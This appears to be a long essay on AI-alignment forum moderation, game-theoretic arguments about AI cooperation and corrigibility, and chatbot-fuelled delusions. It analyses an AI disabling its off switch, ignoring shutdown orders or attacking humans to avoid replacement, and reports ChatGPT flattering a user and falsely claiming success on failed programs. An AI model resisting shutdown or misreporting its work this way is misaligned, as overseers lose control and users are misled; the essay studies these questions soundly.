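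Replying to the complaint, a moderator apologized and blamed a bug for the problem with comments. Members were more like curators than authors, because each could promote other people's work. The moderators treated applications as information for later rounds of invitations. Almost all the researchers they had consulted before the launch had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum. Explaining every decision would need two or three full-time staff, and the moderator feared that rejections without reasons would make people angrier. The student answered that even one sentence would surely annoy people less than silence, as long as they knew not to expect more.

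The moderators had decided that the student didn't qualify. But the one who replied admitted that the moderators might have a blind spot about this kind of work, which they hadn't followed closely and which researchers could publish in ordinary computer science journals. That was a serious weakness, because the system depended on a few people recognizing good research. Within three years, interpretability was the most common topic at MATS. From August 2021, non-members could at least submit work directly to the forum for review.

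### Groupthink and lost ideas

An academic who also used LessWrong objected to the 2023 policy because it came from people who complained that universities ignored them for lacking degrees and peer-reviewed papers. The academic argued that newcomers might know things members didn't, and that explaining a basic idea to an outsider can expose a flaw in it. Ruby answered that this works when newcomers are few, but that a forum where half the posts ignored everything its members had worked out would be useless to anyone trying to make further progress.

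The dispute over coherence arguments shows why the academic had a point. Experienced members had treated the claim about coherence theorems as basic knowledge for years before Elliott Thornley checked it. Ruby's draft advice to rejected authors did allow for such a challenge. It recommended that critics address the reasons people hold a view, which Thornley did theorem by theorem. A newcomer with the same doubt but less knowledge of the literature might well have looked like someone who hadn't done the reading.

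In April 2024 a member whom the moderators had restricted reviewed the records of other restricted members and published the results in *What's with all the bans recently?* The member had expected to find that the moderators were punishing people who worried less about AI, but many of the restricted members were very worried. This is some evidence that the moderators were not censoring opinions, although the member reviewed only a few records and was the only person to interpret them. The member also complained that nobody would say which comments had led to restrictions.

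Oliver Habryka, the head of LessWrong, replied that he owed explanations to established users but relatively little to new ones. He had spent many hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback, and it seldom helped much, except with teenagers and people still learning English. He also tried to set a higher bar for restricting people who disagreed with him.

Nobody knows how much good work the screening kept out. Ruby admitted to mistakes that other people had caught and guessed that there were more. Arnold reviewed one restricted user's comments and concluded that the system probably shouldn't have limited that user. The 2024 restrictions came from an experimental rule that flagged people for repeated downvotes from high-karma users. Moderators checked each case by hand and imposed a limit in about 60 percent of them. These last two examples concern people who were already posting,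 so the error rate for first posts could be quite different.

One reader who browsed the public log soon after it opened came away with more respect for the moderators. Besides crank theories and an article in Chinese, the reader found a lot of fiction and many introductory questions, which would have been fine once a month but not every day. A quick look like this can confirm that most rejected posts are bad, but it is much less likely to catch the mistake that would matter most, which is rejecting a good idea because it was badly written.

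Arnold spent about a month checking how his measures applied to the forum's current users, which is useful but doesn't show how the same people would have fared as beginners. Before the automatic limits began, a commenter had suggested a better test, in which the moderators would check whether the new limits would have blocked any early comments by people who joined three or four years earlier and became good contributors. Even this test would miss anyone who gave up after a rejection. The log could help to find them, but it has no usernames, so it is hard to trace what they did next.

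## Game-theoretic arguments that AI will cooperate, and where they fail

Moderators can reject a muddled post quickly, but proposals that draw on game theory take longer to judge because much of their mathematics is correct. One common argument is that a rational AI will cooperate with people out of self-interest, because the two sides will deal with each other many times and cooperation wins repeated games. On this view, nobody has to work out how to give the AI good values.

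### Why repetition can produce cooperation

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If the game is repeated, each player can punish the other's defection in later rounds. Whether this threat deters defection depends on how much the players value later payoffs. Economists express this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff of 3 is worth 3δ now if it comes one round later and 3δ² if it comes two rounds later. A low δ can mean that a player is impatient, or that the game may well end before the next round.

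Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating in every round is worth

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

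Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14.

This works only if neither player knows which round will be the last. A forum post, *the truly iterated prisoners dilemma*, describes a hundred rounds against an AI that cares only about paperclips. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect there. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. One commenter noted that some noise or uncertainty can make cooperation rational again.

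The calculation also assumes that a betrayed player is still able to punish the traitor, which people doubt when the traitor is a very capable AI. If the AI tries to disable the other player and succeeds, it gets 5 in every round from then on. If it fails, it gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, like any other defector.

| AI's choice and result, at δ = 0.9 | Total value |
|---|---|
| Cooperate forever | 30 |
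| Attack and succeed | 50 |
| Attack and fail | 14 |

With a chance of success *p*, attacking pays when 50*p* + 14(1 − *p*) > 30, which means any *p* above about 44 percent.

More patience barely helps, because a patient AI puts more weight on lasting peace but also on a lasting victory. For any δ of at least 0.5, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2δ), which is 49.5 percent at δ = 0.99 and never reaches 50. Harsher punishment helps more. If a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing after the first round, the threshold at δ = 0.9 rises to about 56 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but the claim that "cooperation wins repeated games" depends on how likely an attack is to succeed, which the original argument leaves out.

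### The folk theorem

Even when no player can disable another, repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. According to the folk theorem, if sufficiently patient players repeat a game without a known end, any average payoffs the game allows can arise in an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than they could secure alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 each round by defecting. Cooperating in every round, for 3 each, is an equilibrium. So is defecting in every round, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0. There are also lopsided equilibria. In one, people always cooperate, the AI cooperates only in every other round, and both sides defect forever if anyone departs from this pattern. People then average 1.5 a round and the AI averages 4. At δ = 0.9, people would do worse by refusing, since refusal leads to 1 a round forever.

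The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen or on what terms. *AI Legal Personhood*, a proposal for giving AI systems graduated legal rights, misses this distinction when it cites a model by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein as a "game-theoretic proof" that AI rights enhance human safety. In the published version, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the game has two equilibria, and in one of them both sides attack.

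Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the problem with Salib in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), pointing out that repeated games have many equilibria. He gave the Cold War as an example. As Filan remembered it, the mathematician John von Neumann had wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union at once, reasoning that if war was coming tomorrow, it might as well start today. The two countries never fought an all-out war, but the folk theorem doesn't explain why they ended up in that equilibrium rather than one in which they did.

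### Comparative advantage

Another argument for peace relies on trade. Salib and Goldstein explain the economics with the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant. Alice could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because her own half hour is worth $500, so she saves $200. Betty is worse at the job but has a comparative advantage in it, since she gives up less by doing it. Likewise, an AI that is better than people at everything might still gain by hiring them.

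The theorem doesn't show that a superhuman AI would keep humanity alive and reasonably paid, though some people infer this from it. Suppose Alice will pay at most $500 for a job, but food and rent cost Betty $600 for each job she can get. Betty then can't live on the work. And if Alice could take Betty's house without penalty, saving $200 on a tax return would give her little reason not to. The theorem compares trading with not trading when each side keeps what it owns, so it doesn't cover cases where one side can take the other's property.

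In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues against the expectation that superintelligent AI will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 0.000000045 percent of the Sun's light. For an AI that used the rest, giving up that light would be proportionally about the same as a man with $170 billion giving up $77. Yudkowsky argues that very rich people don't give $77 to everyone who would like it.

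*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses two of Yudkowsky's other examples. Comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory once there were cars. A horse could still pull a cart in 1930, but its work wasn't necessarily worth the price of its hay. Comparative advantage also didn't make trade with Native Americans more profitable for Europeans than taking their land.

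### Promises that nobody can enforce

The simplest way out of a prisoner's dilemma is a binding agreement to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein explain that people and AI systems couldn't just sign a peace treaty, because if the AI broke it and won, there would be no courts left to enforce it and perhaps no people left to sue.

Some proposals assume that something other than courts can enforce cooperation. *alignment via rational selfish cooperation* relies on an AI that cooperates with anyone who would cooperate conditionally, and defects against everyone else. Its "prudent-bot" game theory comes from the 2014 work on cooperation by proof, which requires that players can read each other's source code. But people have no source code to show an AI, and nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will treat them. A commenter added that "cooperation" is clear in the prisoner's dilemma but much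 harder to define in real life, where doing so comes close to restating the alignment problem.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* relies instead on trust, arguing that legal rights would give AI systems less reason to deceive and manipulate people and would allow a more open relationship. That is plausible for an AI whose only secret is a wish to avoid deletion. An AI that wanted more than the law allowed would still have something to hide, and people might not be able to distinguish it from the first kind until it acted.

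### The off-switch game

Professional researchers use models that are just as simple. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action. The robot can bypass its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. It wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which, and will switch the robot off if the action is bad.

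| Robot's choice | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the human decides rationally, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the robot learns from the decision about what the human wants.

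They also showed when the incentive disappears. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because the car already has its destination and the toddler can't judge its driving. If a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, a robot that is 60 percent sure its action is good expects 2 from acting at once. If the human makes the right call with probability *c*, letting the human decide is worth 6*c* − 4(1 − *c*) = 10*c* − 4, which is more than 2 only if *c* is above 0.6. If the robot is 95 percent sure, *c* must be above 0.95. In each case the human has to be more reliable than the robot is confident, so a robot that keeps learning may eventually stop deferring to anyone who makes mistakes.

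Making the robot permanently unsure is not much of a solution because, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the AI can have a reason to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational, because each sees only part of the situation. The human may make the wrong decision if the AI knows something it can't pass on.

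### Carey's sign error

All these versions assume that the robot is uncertain in the right way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. In CIRL, the general framework behind the off-switch game, an AI tries to help a person whose goals it has to learn.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and the human knows which case applies. The robot's reward function has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error that makes it assign +54 to the bad case.

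| | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky action | 2 | −50 |
| Value to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
| Value of the safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action in both cases, so nothing it learns from the human can change its choice. If the human orders it to shut down, it treats the order as evidence about which case it is in and carries on. The robot is in the bad case 5 percent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95 percent can contribute at most 1.9, so people would be better off without the robot.

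Forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders fixes this example. The human orders the safe action and switches the robot off if it disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a course of action in which the switch doesn't work, it will choose that one.

The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this robot, because it requires the robot to have correct beliefs about the human's goals given the evidence. Carey thought this was an odd thing to rely on, since an off switch is meant to work when other precautions have failed. He preferred designs that need only one small, carefully checked component to be correct.

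*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an AI may be unable to work out a person's goal even from perfectly chosen actions. Suppose one action is best for the person's real goal, while that action and one other tie for best under a rival goal. If the AI starts out considering the two goals equally likely, and assumes the person picks at random among the best actions, then seeing the person take the shared action raises its confidence in the real goal to only two-thirds. The paper studies a remedy in which people choose actions partly to teach the AI, and the AI interprets them with that in mind.

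### AI rights for human safety

The off-switch game assumes a robot whose goal is to help. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, instead consider an AI whose goals partly conflict with ours. They focus on systems of "moderate power", which could do great damage but might lose a war against humanity.

Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist. Governments would side with the company, so the AI's best plan may be to disempower people in general. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma,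 so both sides attack.

Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, since it already expects the worst, but a right not to be deleted might. In Salib and Goldstein's model of this right, people exploit the AI's labor and get 3,500, while the AI obeys and gets 1,500 instead of the 1,000 it would get by fighting. But when they tried slightly different numbers, they found the result fragile. People will accept the arrangement only if they get more than 3,000, and the AI only if it gets more than 1,000. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough to satisfy both. The AI would also have to trust people to respect the right after it went against their interests.

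They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce a deal of that size, because both sides and the courts will still be there if someone breaks it. Without courts, the exchange has the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay ends up with 2 instead of 5, so the buyer does better by being honest and getting 3. An attack still yields 5,000, but it ends all trade. After 1,667 honest exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking.

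### Checking the calculation

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. This is wrong for many discount factors, because with a discount factor of δ the total value of trade cannot exceed 3/(1 − δ), however long trade lasts. That limit is 30 at δ = 0.9 and 3,000 at δ = 0.999, and it exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. This may require less patience than it seems to, since a factor of 0.9994 a day is about 0.80 a year. But if the two sides traded once a year, they would need almost unlimited patience.

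The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, regardless of what it has already earned. An AI that made 1,667 trades and then attacked would lose the proceeds of all of them. This assumption affects the result in the article's appendix, which analyzes a game of exactly three rounds. Each exchange there is worth 4 to each side and a lone attack is worth 10, so three exchanges (12) beat an attack. But an AI that kept its earnings could trade twice, attack in the third round and finish with 4 + 4 + 10 = 18. Both sides would foresee this, and cooperation would unravel from the last round back to the first. Elsewhere the article acknowledges that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. In such a game, cooperation can hold even if an attacker keeps its earnings, provided that both sides are patient enough.

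There is also a slip about equilibria. At one point Salib and Goldstein write that contract rights could make cooperation the "dominant strategy", which would mean that it was best whatever the other side did. Later they correctly call the new game a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other side cooperates, and attacking is best if the other side attacks. How much suspicion the peace can survive depends on the value of trade. If each side chooses once between attacking and trading for good, the thresholds are:

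| Value of long-run trade to each side | Chance of being attacked above which it is better to attack |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 94% |

So with 1,667 exchanges' worth of expected trade, peace is an equilibrium, but a one-in-a-thousand fear of attack could destroy it. Salib and Goldstein expect far larger gains from trade. They also suggest granting AI systems rights early, while they are still too weak to be a threat. People would be giving something up, which would make this a credible sign that they meant to cooperate.

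### Critics and replies

Filan pressed Salib on what happens if AI systems improve faster than people. Both sides might foresee a day when the AI could win easily and no longer needed human help. People would want to strike before that day, and the AI would want to strike before they did, so war would begin right away. Trade could bring that day closer by making the AI richer.

Salib told Filan to be "medium worried". He agreed that a predictable war in the near future would wreck the scheme, which works only if both sides think profitable trade could continue indefinitely. But he said a large difference in power doesn't make war inevitable. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, yet it buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because even an easy war costs something. Filan asked whether that meant nobody should investigate how long trade with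 AI would stay profitable, in case the answer was discouraging. Salib thought it was better on average to know, because people could use the law to make lasting trade more likely.

The published article describes how an AI's rights could depend on its not improving its own abilities without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. An AI with property and contracts would have something to lose by breaking these rules. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make matters worse if a moderately powerful AI used its wealth to become unbeatable. But they think rights are more likely to reduce the danger, since in their model such an AI would otherwise attack. Someone who doubts that war is the likely default has less reason to accept this risk.

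Filan raised the possibility that AI systems would pay people less than they need to live. An AI might also find it too much trouble to explain a job to a human, even one as simple as sweeping around delicate servers. Salib agreed that both could happen. Unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself, so its own time isn't scarce, but Salib and Goldstein argue in their article that something else will be. If chips are scarce, an AI may hire people for any work that would otherwise use up chips, because people don't need chips to live. If energy is scarce, people compete with the AI for something they do need, and Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

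A reader of *ai rights for human safety*, the forum post about the paper, asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply cited a discussion of comparative advantage, as well as cost disease, the tendency of slow, labor-intensive work to take a growing share of the economy as everything else gets cheaper. Cost disease could help people who still have work to sell, but it doesn't show that such work will exist.

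Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives a different reason for AI systems to respect human property, one that doesn't depend on human labor. Each AI would fear that if expropriation became normal, it might be next. Assadi compares this to Alaska, where the other 49 states could change the law and take about $1 trillion of property, but don't (see also Filan's interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, 2026). Yudkowsky's example of Native Americans counts against this argument, because European settlers took their land for centuries while still enforcing property rights among themselves. The fear of being next protects people only if AI systems see humans as members of the same group, as other Americans see Alaskans.

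Forum writers have built on the rights proposal too. *When the AI Dam Breaks* suggests that the case for AI danger may depend on one side having tried to enslave the other. In Salib and Goldstein's model, enslavement accounts for only half of the AI's motive. The AI also wants the resources that people use for their own purposes, and would still want them if freed. *From Conflict to Coexistence* praises their article as a rare exception in a field with almost no formal game theory about humans and advanced AI. This overlooks the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the human and robot in that game could represent the whole human race and all its AI systems.

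### From the payoff table to real AI

Any careful reader can find the mistakes about discounting and dominant strategies, and an author can fix them without giving up the proposal. The fourth check, whether the model describes real systems, separates sound uses of game theory from unsound ones. The formula for permanent punishment is correct in both. It applies to two shops on the same street because neither can abolish the other and both expect to be open next year. Someone who applies it to "any rational AI" assumes that AI systems meet the same conditions without having examined any.

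It is even unclear who the players are. Punishment deters an AI only if it falls on that AI or on one it cares about. If a company retires a model and trains a successor, a threat against the successor may not deter the original. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player but say they haven't settled how to count them. They argue that copies with identical goals might act as one. If the copies have different goals, one AI's promise to trade peacefully might not bind the others.

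The professional models also depend on conditions that may not hold, but the papers state many of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that an AI's deference comes from uncertainty about what people want, together with the assumption that people choose well, which showed Carey where to look for a counterexample. Salib and Goldstein said their plan fails if trade with humans stops being worthwhile, which economists can investigate. Someone who claims only that cooperation is rational gives critics no such starting point, and still has to say how likely an attack is to succeed, how patient the AI is, and what it would lose if people were gone.

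## 2025 and 2026: proposals written with chatbots

From early 2025, forum moderators saw more and more proposals from people who had left work such as the arithmetic in a payoff table to a chatbot. These texts were long and looked formal. Many presented a named framework and used words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence" without defining them. The chatbot had often also told its user that the idea was important.

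In July 2025 Raymond Arnold, the moderator who had announced LessWrong's stricter rules for newcomers two years earlier, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were describing themselves as case studies, saying they had discovered "an emergent, recursive process" while talking to a language model. A colleague's table showed a recent average closer to 8 a day, up from less than 1. One moderator thought this average looked low, because about 30 new users were waiting for review on a typical morning and the team rejected most of them for AI-written text.

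Chatbots were probably sending people to LessWrong. A commenter spent 20 minutes asking several of them where to post such a discovery, and every one suggested that site. Other forums had the same trouble. According to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, the moderators of a pro-AI Reddit community had been quietly banning people who believed they had made "some sort of incredible discovery".

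In mid-2025, LessWrong's *Moderation Log*, the site's public record of rejections, displayed ten rejected posts. Seven had broken a rule against work written by a language model or with heavy help from one. One author's project had started four weeks earlier with a request for a picture of a toasted sandwich. Another author had built a "symbolic logic scaffold" on top of a chatbot, and a third described time as having three dimensions.

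By early 2026 Arnold was seeing fewer of these and more posts that were harder to judge. Typically, someone with a degree in another subject had spent months with ChatGPT on interpretability experiments, such as switching off part of a network to see what changed. They admitted they weren't an expert and seemed to have made an honest effort to check the work. The posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

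### Three weeks near Toronto

In *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, Hill and Freedman (2025) reconstructed one case for *The New York Times* from a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who hadn't finished high school, asked ChatGPT to explain π after his son showed him a video about it. Brooks remarked that current ways of modeling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

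Over the next three weeks Brooks spent 300 hours on a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time. ChatGPT gave it names such as Chronoarithmics and wrote programs that were supposed to use it to break standard encryption. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success anyway. Brooks then tried to warn the National Security Agency and many others. The only reply came from a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof.

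Brooks had doubts all along and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the work was real. It reassured him every time. He finally described the project to Google's Gemini, which replied that the chance of it being true was "approaching 0%".

Hill and Freedman gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and asked for the next reply. Both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. The test was small and the models are now old, but it suggests that starting a new conversation helped Brooks more than switching to Gemini did.

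The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed the formulas for the reporters and found that the formulas mixed the exact meanings of technical terms with looser ones. Alignment frameworks can mix the meanings of "coherence" in the same way. In decision theory, a coherent agent has preferences that meet certain conditions, while in ordinary English the word only means that the parts fit together. A reader who mistakes the ordinary meaning for the technical one will think the author has proved something.

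### How praise becomes confidence

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or praise its user regardless of the idea's merits. It comes partly from training, in which people rate the model's replies and tend to rate flattering ones highly. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a LessWrong post from July 2025, adds that models are very good at guessing from small clues what a particular user wants. If someone writes like a serious researcher close to a breakthrough, the model will reply as that researcher's assistant might in a film.

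Long conversations make this worse. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who reviewed Brooks's transcript, compared chatbots to improvising actors who keep building on the scene so far. Advice to get some sleep would fit poorly in a scene about a world-changing discovery. By then ChatGPT could also draw on earlier chats, so a new chat didn't necessarily give Brooks a fresh start.

People may also trust a machine's praise too much. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* points out that if a drinking buddy calls you a genius, you know he's probably teasing. The same words are harder to dismiss when they come from a seemingly rational machine that a leading company trained in an enormous data center.

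Praise is evidence for an idea only if good ideas get more of it than bad ones. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{praise})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{praise})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{praise}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{praise}\mid\text{bad})}$$

Suppose that one amateur theory in a thousand is good. A strict critic and a sycophantic chatbot both praise 99 percent of good theories, but the critic praises only 5 percent of bad ones, while the chatbot praises 95 percent. These invented numbers illustrate how much the two kinds of praise differ as evidence. The table gives the probability that a theory is good after several favorable verdicts, assuming each verdict is independent.

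| Favorable verdicts | From strict critics | From sycophantic chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 89% | 0.1% |

A user who mistakes the chatbot for a strict critic will be 89 percent sure after asking three times, when the correct probability is still about one in a thousand. Asking 50 times in the same conversation adds even less evidence, because the answers aren't independent.

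Models sometimes refuse to validate a user's delusions. *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025) used one model to play nine users with increasingly severe symptoms, including one whose curiosity about prime numbers grew into a new "prime framework", and recorded how other models responded. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, told one of these users to seek immediate clinical help instead of validation.

### A test for would-be discoverers

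*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a September 2025 forum post by eggsyntax, lists warning signs that people in Brooks's position can check for, such as a chatbot confirming the breakthrough in a long conversation or telling the user that their doubts show the idea is valid.

The test has three steps.

1. *Ask a fresh model.* Choose a leading model that has never seen the idea, preferably through a new account with memory turned off. Decide how much weight to give its answer before reading it. Then attach a description of the idea and ask for a critical analysis.
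2. *Make a prediction that could fail.* State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publish what it predicts, and run an experiment that would show if it were false.
3. *Ask people.* Write the shortest and clearest version possible, include the model's evaluation, and invite others to repeat it.

The suggested prompt for the first step calls the idea "the attached project", since models tend to be kinder if they know that the user wrote it. It mentions that some people do interesting research with language models and others have been fooled, then asks which this is, with a probability for each. The post warns against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

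Charlie Steiner, another forum member, objected to the second step. Scientists often work without a hypothesis, for example when they build equipment or collect observations. They also explain other people's results or leave the experiment to others. Steiner thought a list of requirements would make readers feel excluded. He would instead ask whether the author knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists.

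eggsyntax agreed with most of this but was reluctant to write it into the post. Many of the failed theories were fuzzy descriptions that couldn't predict anything. If the post said that science doesn't always need predictions, people with such theories would assume that theirs was an exception.

Steiner was right about science, and eggsyntax was probably right about the readers. The second step has a bigger problem when applied to alignment. The post exempts pure mathematics from it, but a conceptual alignment proposal often isn't pure mathematics and still can't be tested by any safe experiment. The next best option is for its author to say in advance what sort of counterexample would refute the proposal. The inventor of *M* = *H* × *A* could have promised to give it up if anyone found a case in which *M* rises while *H* falls, and someone would have found one quickly.

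### Models as referees

The first step also assumes that a model can tell a good idea from a bad one. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* had denied this two months earlier. It called AI value judgments "pretty much fake" and said that a model would describe anything more coherent than a 3 out of 10 as good. It said that asking for brutal honesty didn't help, because the model would then criticize good and bad ideas alike.

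That warning was reasonable in mid-2025, but it is out of date for mathematics. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that many mathematicians now ask language models to check their proofs. Google has built a system with a separate part for verifying mathematical text. Before the 2026 deadline for STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, the organizers offered authors feedback from a Gemini-based tool, which STOC's *Experimental Program* describes as optimized for mathematical rigor. But in May 2026 models still missed many errors and reported some that didn't exist.

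There is much less evidence about conceptual arguments, but one exchange under Arnold's posts in early 2026 offers a hint. A commenter argued that the forum should stop asking whether an AI had written a text and judge its quality instead. As a demonstration, the commenter added a version of the same argument by Claude Opus 4.6, which had taken a tenth of the time. Arnold found this version nearly empty because it called for a signal of quality, which nobody disputed, and skipped the difficulty of producing one. The commenter reread it, agreed, and decided that checking for AI text was useful after all, at least for a while. The model was writing an argument here, not reviewing one, but a model's review could also read well and contain little.

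It is hard to measure how well models review conceptual work because there is no agreed set of correct answers to check their reviews against. Researchers could test models on old arguments with known flaws, such as the argument that any agent that avoids exploitation must maximize expected utility. But a model may have seen Elliott Thornley's refutation during training, and could be recalling the flaw rather than finding it. Until someone runs a better test, it makes sense to use a fresh model to look for undefined terms and broken derivations, and to give little weight to its opinion that a formal model describes real AI.

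### New rules

Forums, preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before peer review) and conferences all changed their rules in these two years.

| Venue | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | March 2025 | No AI text from first-time writers; others must vouch for everything and spend at least a minute per 50 words |
| SocArXiv | November 2025 | No new papers on AI topics for about three months, with some exceptions for empirical social science |
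| arXiv | January 2026 | First-time submitters need an endorsement from an established author in their field |
| LessWrong | March 2026 | Text that an AI wrote or substantially edited must go in a labeled block |
| arXiv | May 2026 | One-year ban for submitting unchecked AI text |
| EA Forum | July 2026 | Automatic labels on posts with a lot of AI text |
| STOC 2027 | 2026 | At most five submissions per author, all public, each with a video of an author explaining the work |

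Under LessWrong's 2025 rule, an established member who used AI to write a 2,000-word post had to spend at least 40 minutes on it and avoid the typical style of a chatbot. The moderators later admitted that this amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently on existing users". The 2026 rule openly allows AI text as long as the author labels it, and it subjects established members' posts to the same automatic detector as newcomers' posts. LessWrong warned new users that a post that was mostly labeled AI text would still probably fail review.

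The 2025 policy makes an unusual exception for AI agents, which may post without a human partner if they have information that isn't widely known and believe, after careful consideration, that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely. In 2026 some new users wrote to Arnold that Claude had told them it was important that it talk to its creators. He thought this was just another kind of role-play, but he could imagine a time when it wouldn't be.

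The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. This failed because some people who had used AI only for research wrote unnecessary disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text and said they had edited it substantially. The forum now runs a commercial detector called Pangram on each post and uses three labels, which range from "Partly AI-written" to almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label, and authors can dispute the result.

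By contrast, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, adopted a policy that relies on human judgment. It had first paused AI papers to relieve the moderators, encourage authors to go elsewhere and give the team time to write the policy, according to its director, Philip Cohen. He wrote that the moderators would not defer to automated systems or enter a technological arms race, and he did not promise perfect consistency.

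arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics, physics and computing, received more than 30,000 papers in March 2026, its first month above that number. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* gives examples of what can lead to a ban, such as a paper in which the chatbot's offer to make further changes is still in the text. After the year is up, the author must get each paper into a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. The Next Web notes that this will catch only the most careless.

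The change to the endorsement rule mainly affects newcomers at universities. Until January, first-time submitters with an email address from a reputable institution didn't need an endorsement, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Now they have to find an established author to endorse them, as self-taught authors without such an address already did.

STOC's rules are the most interesting for alignment, because theoretical computer scientists can check one another's proofs and still found that checking proofs wasn't enough. The 2027 program committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but an author must explain the result on video.

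### Testimony or content

LessWrong's moderators based their 2026 rule partly on an essay titled "LLM-generated text is not testimony". When people read an argument, they also want to know what its author believes and why. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, "I didn't write that sentence" is a bad answer. A person who has written every sentence has at least had a chance to notice the weak ones. A long post also used to take much longer to write than to read, so readers could infer that somebody had thought the idea worth the effort.

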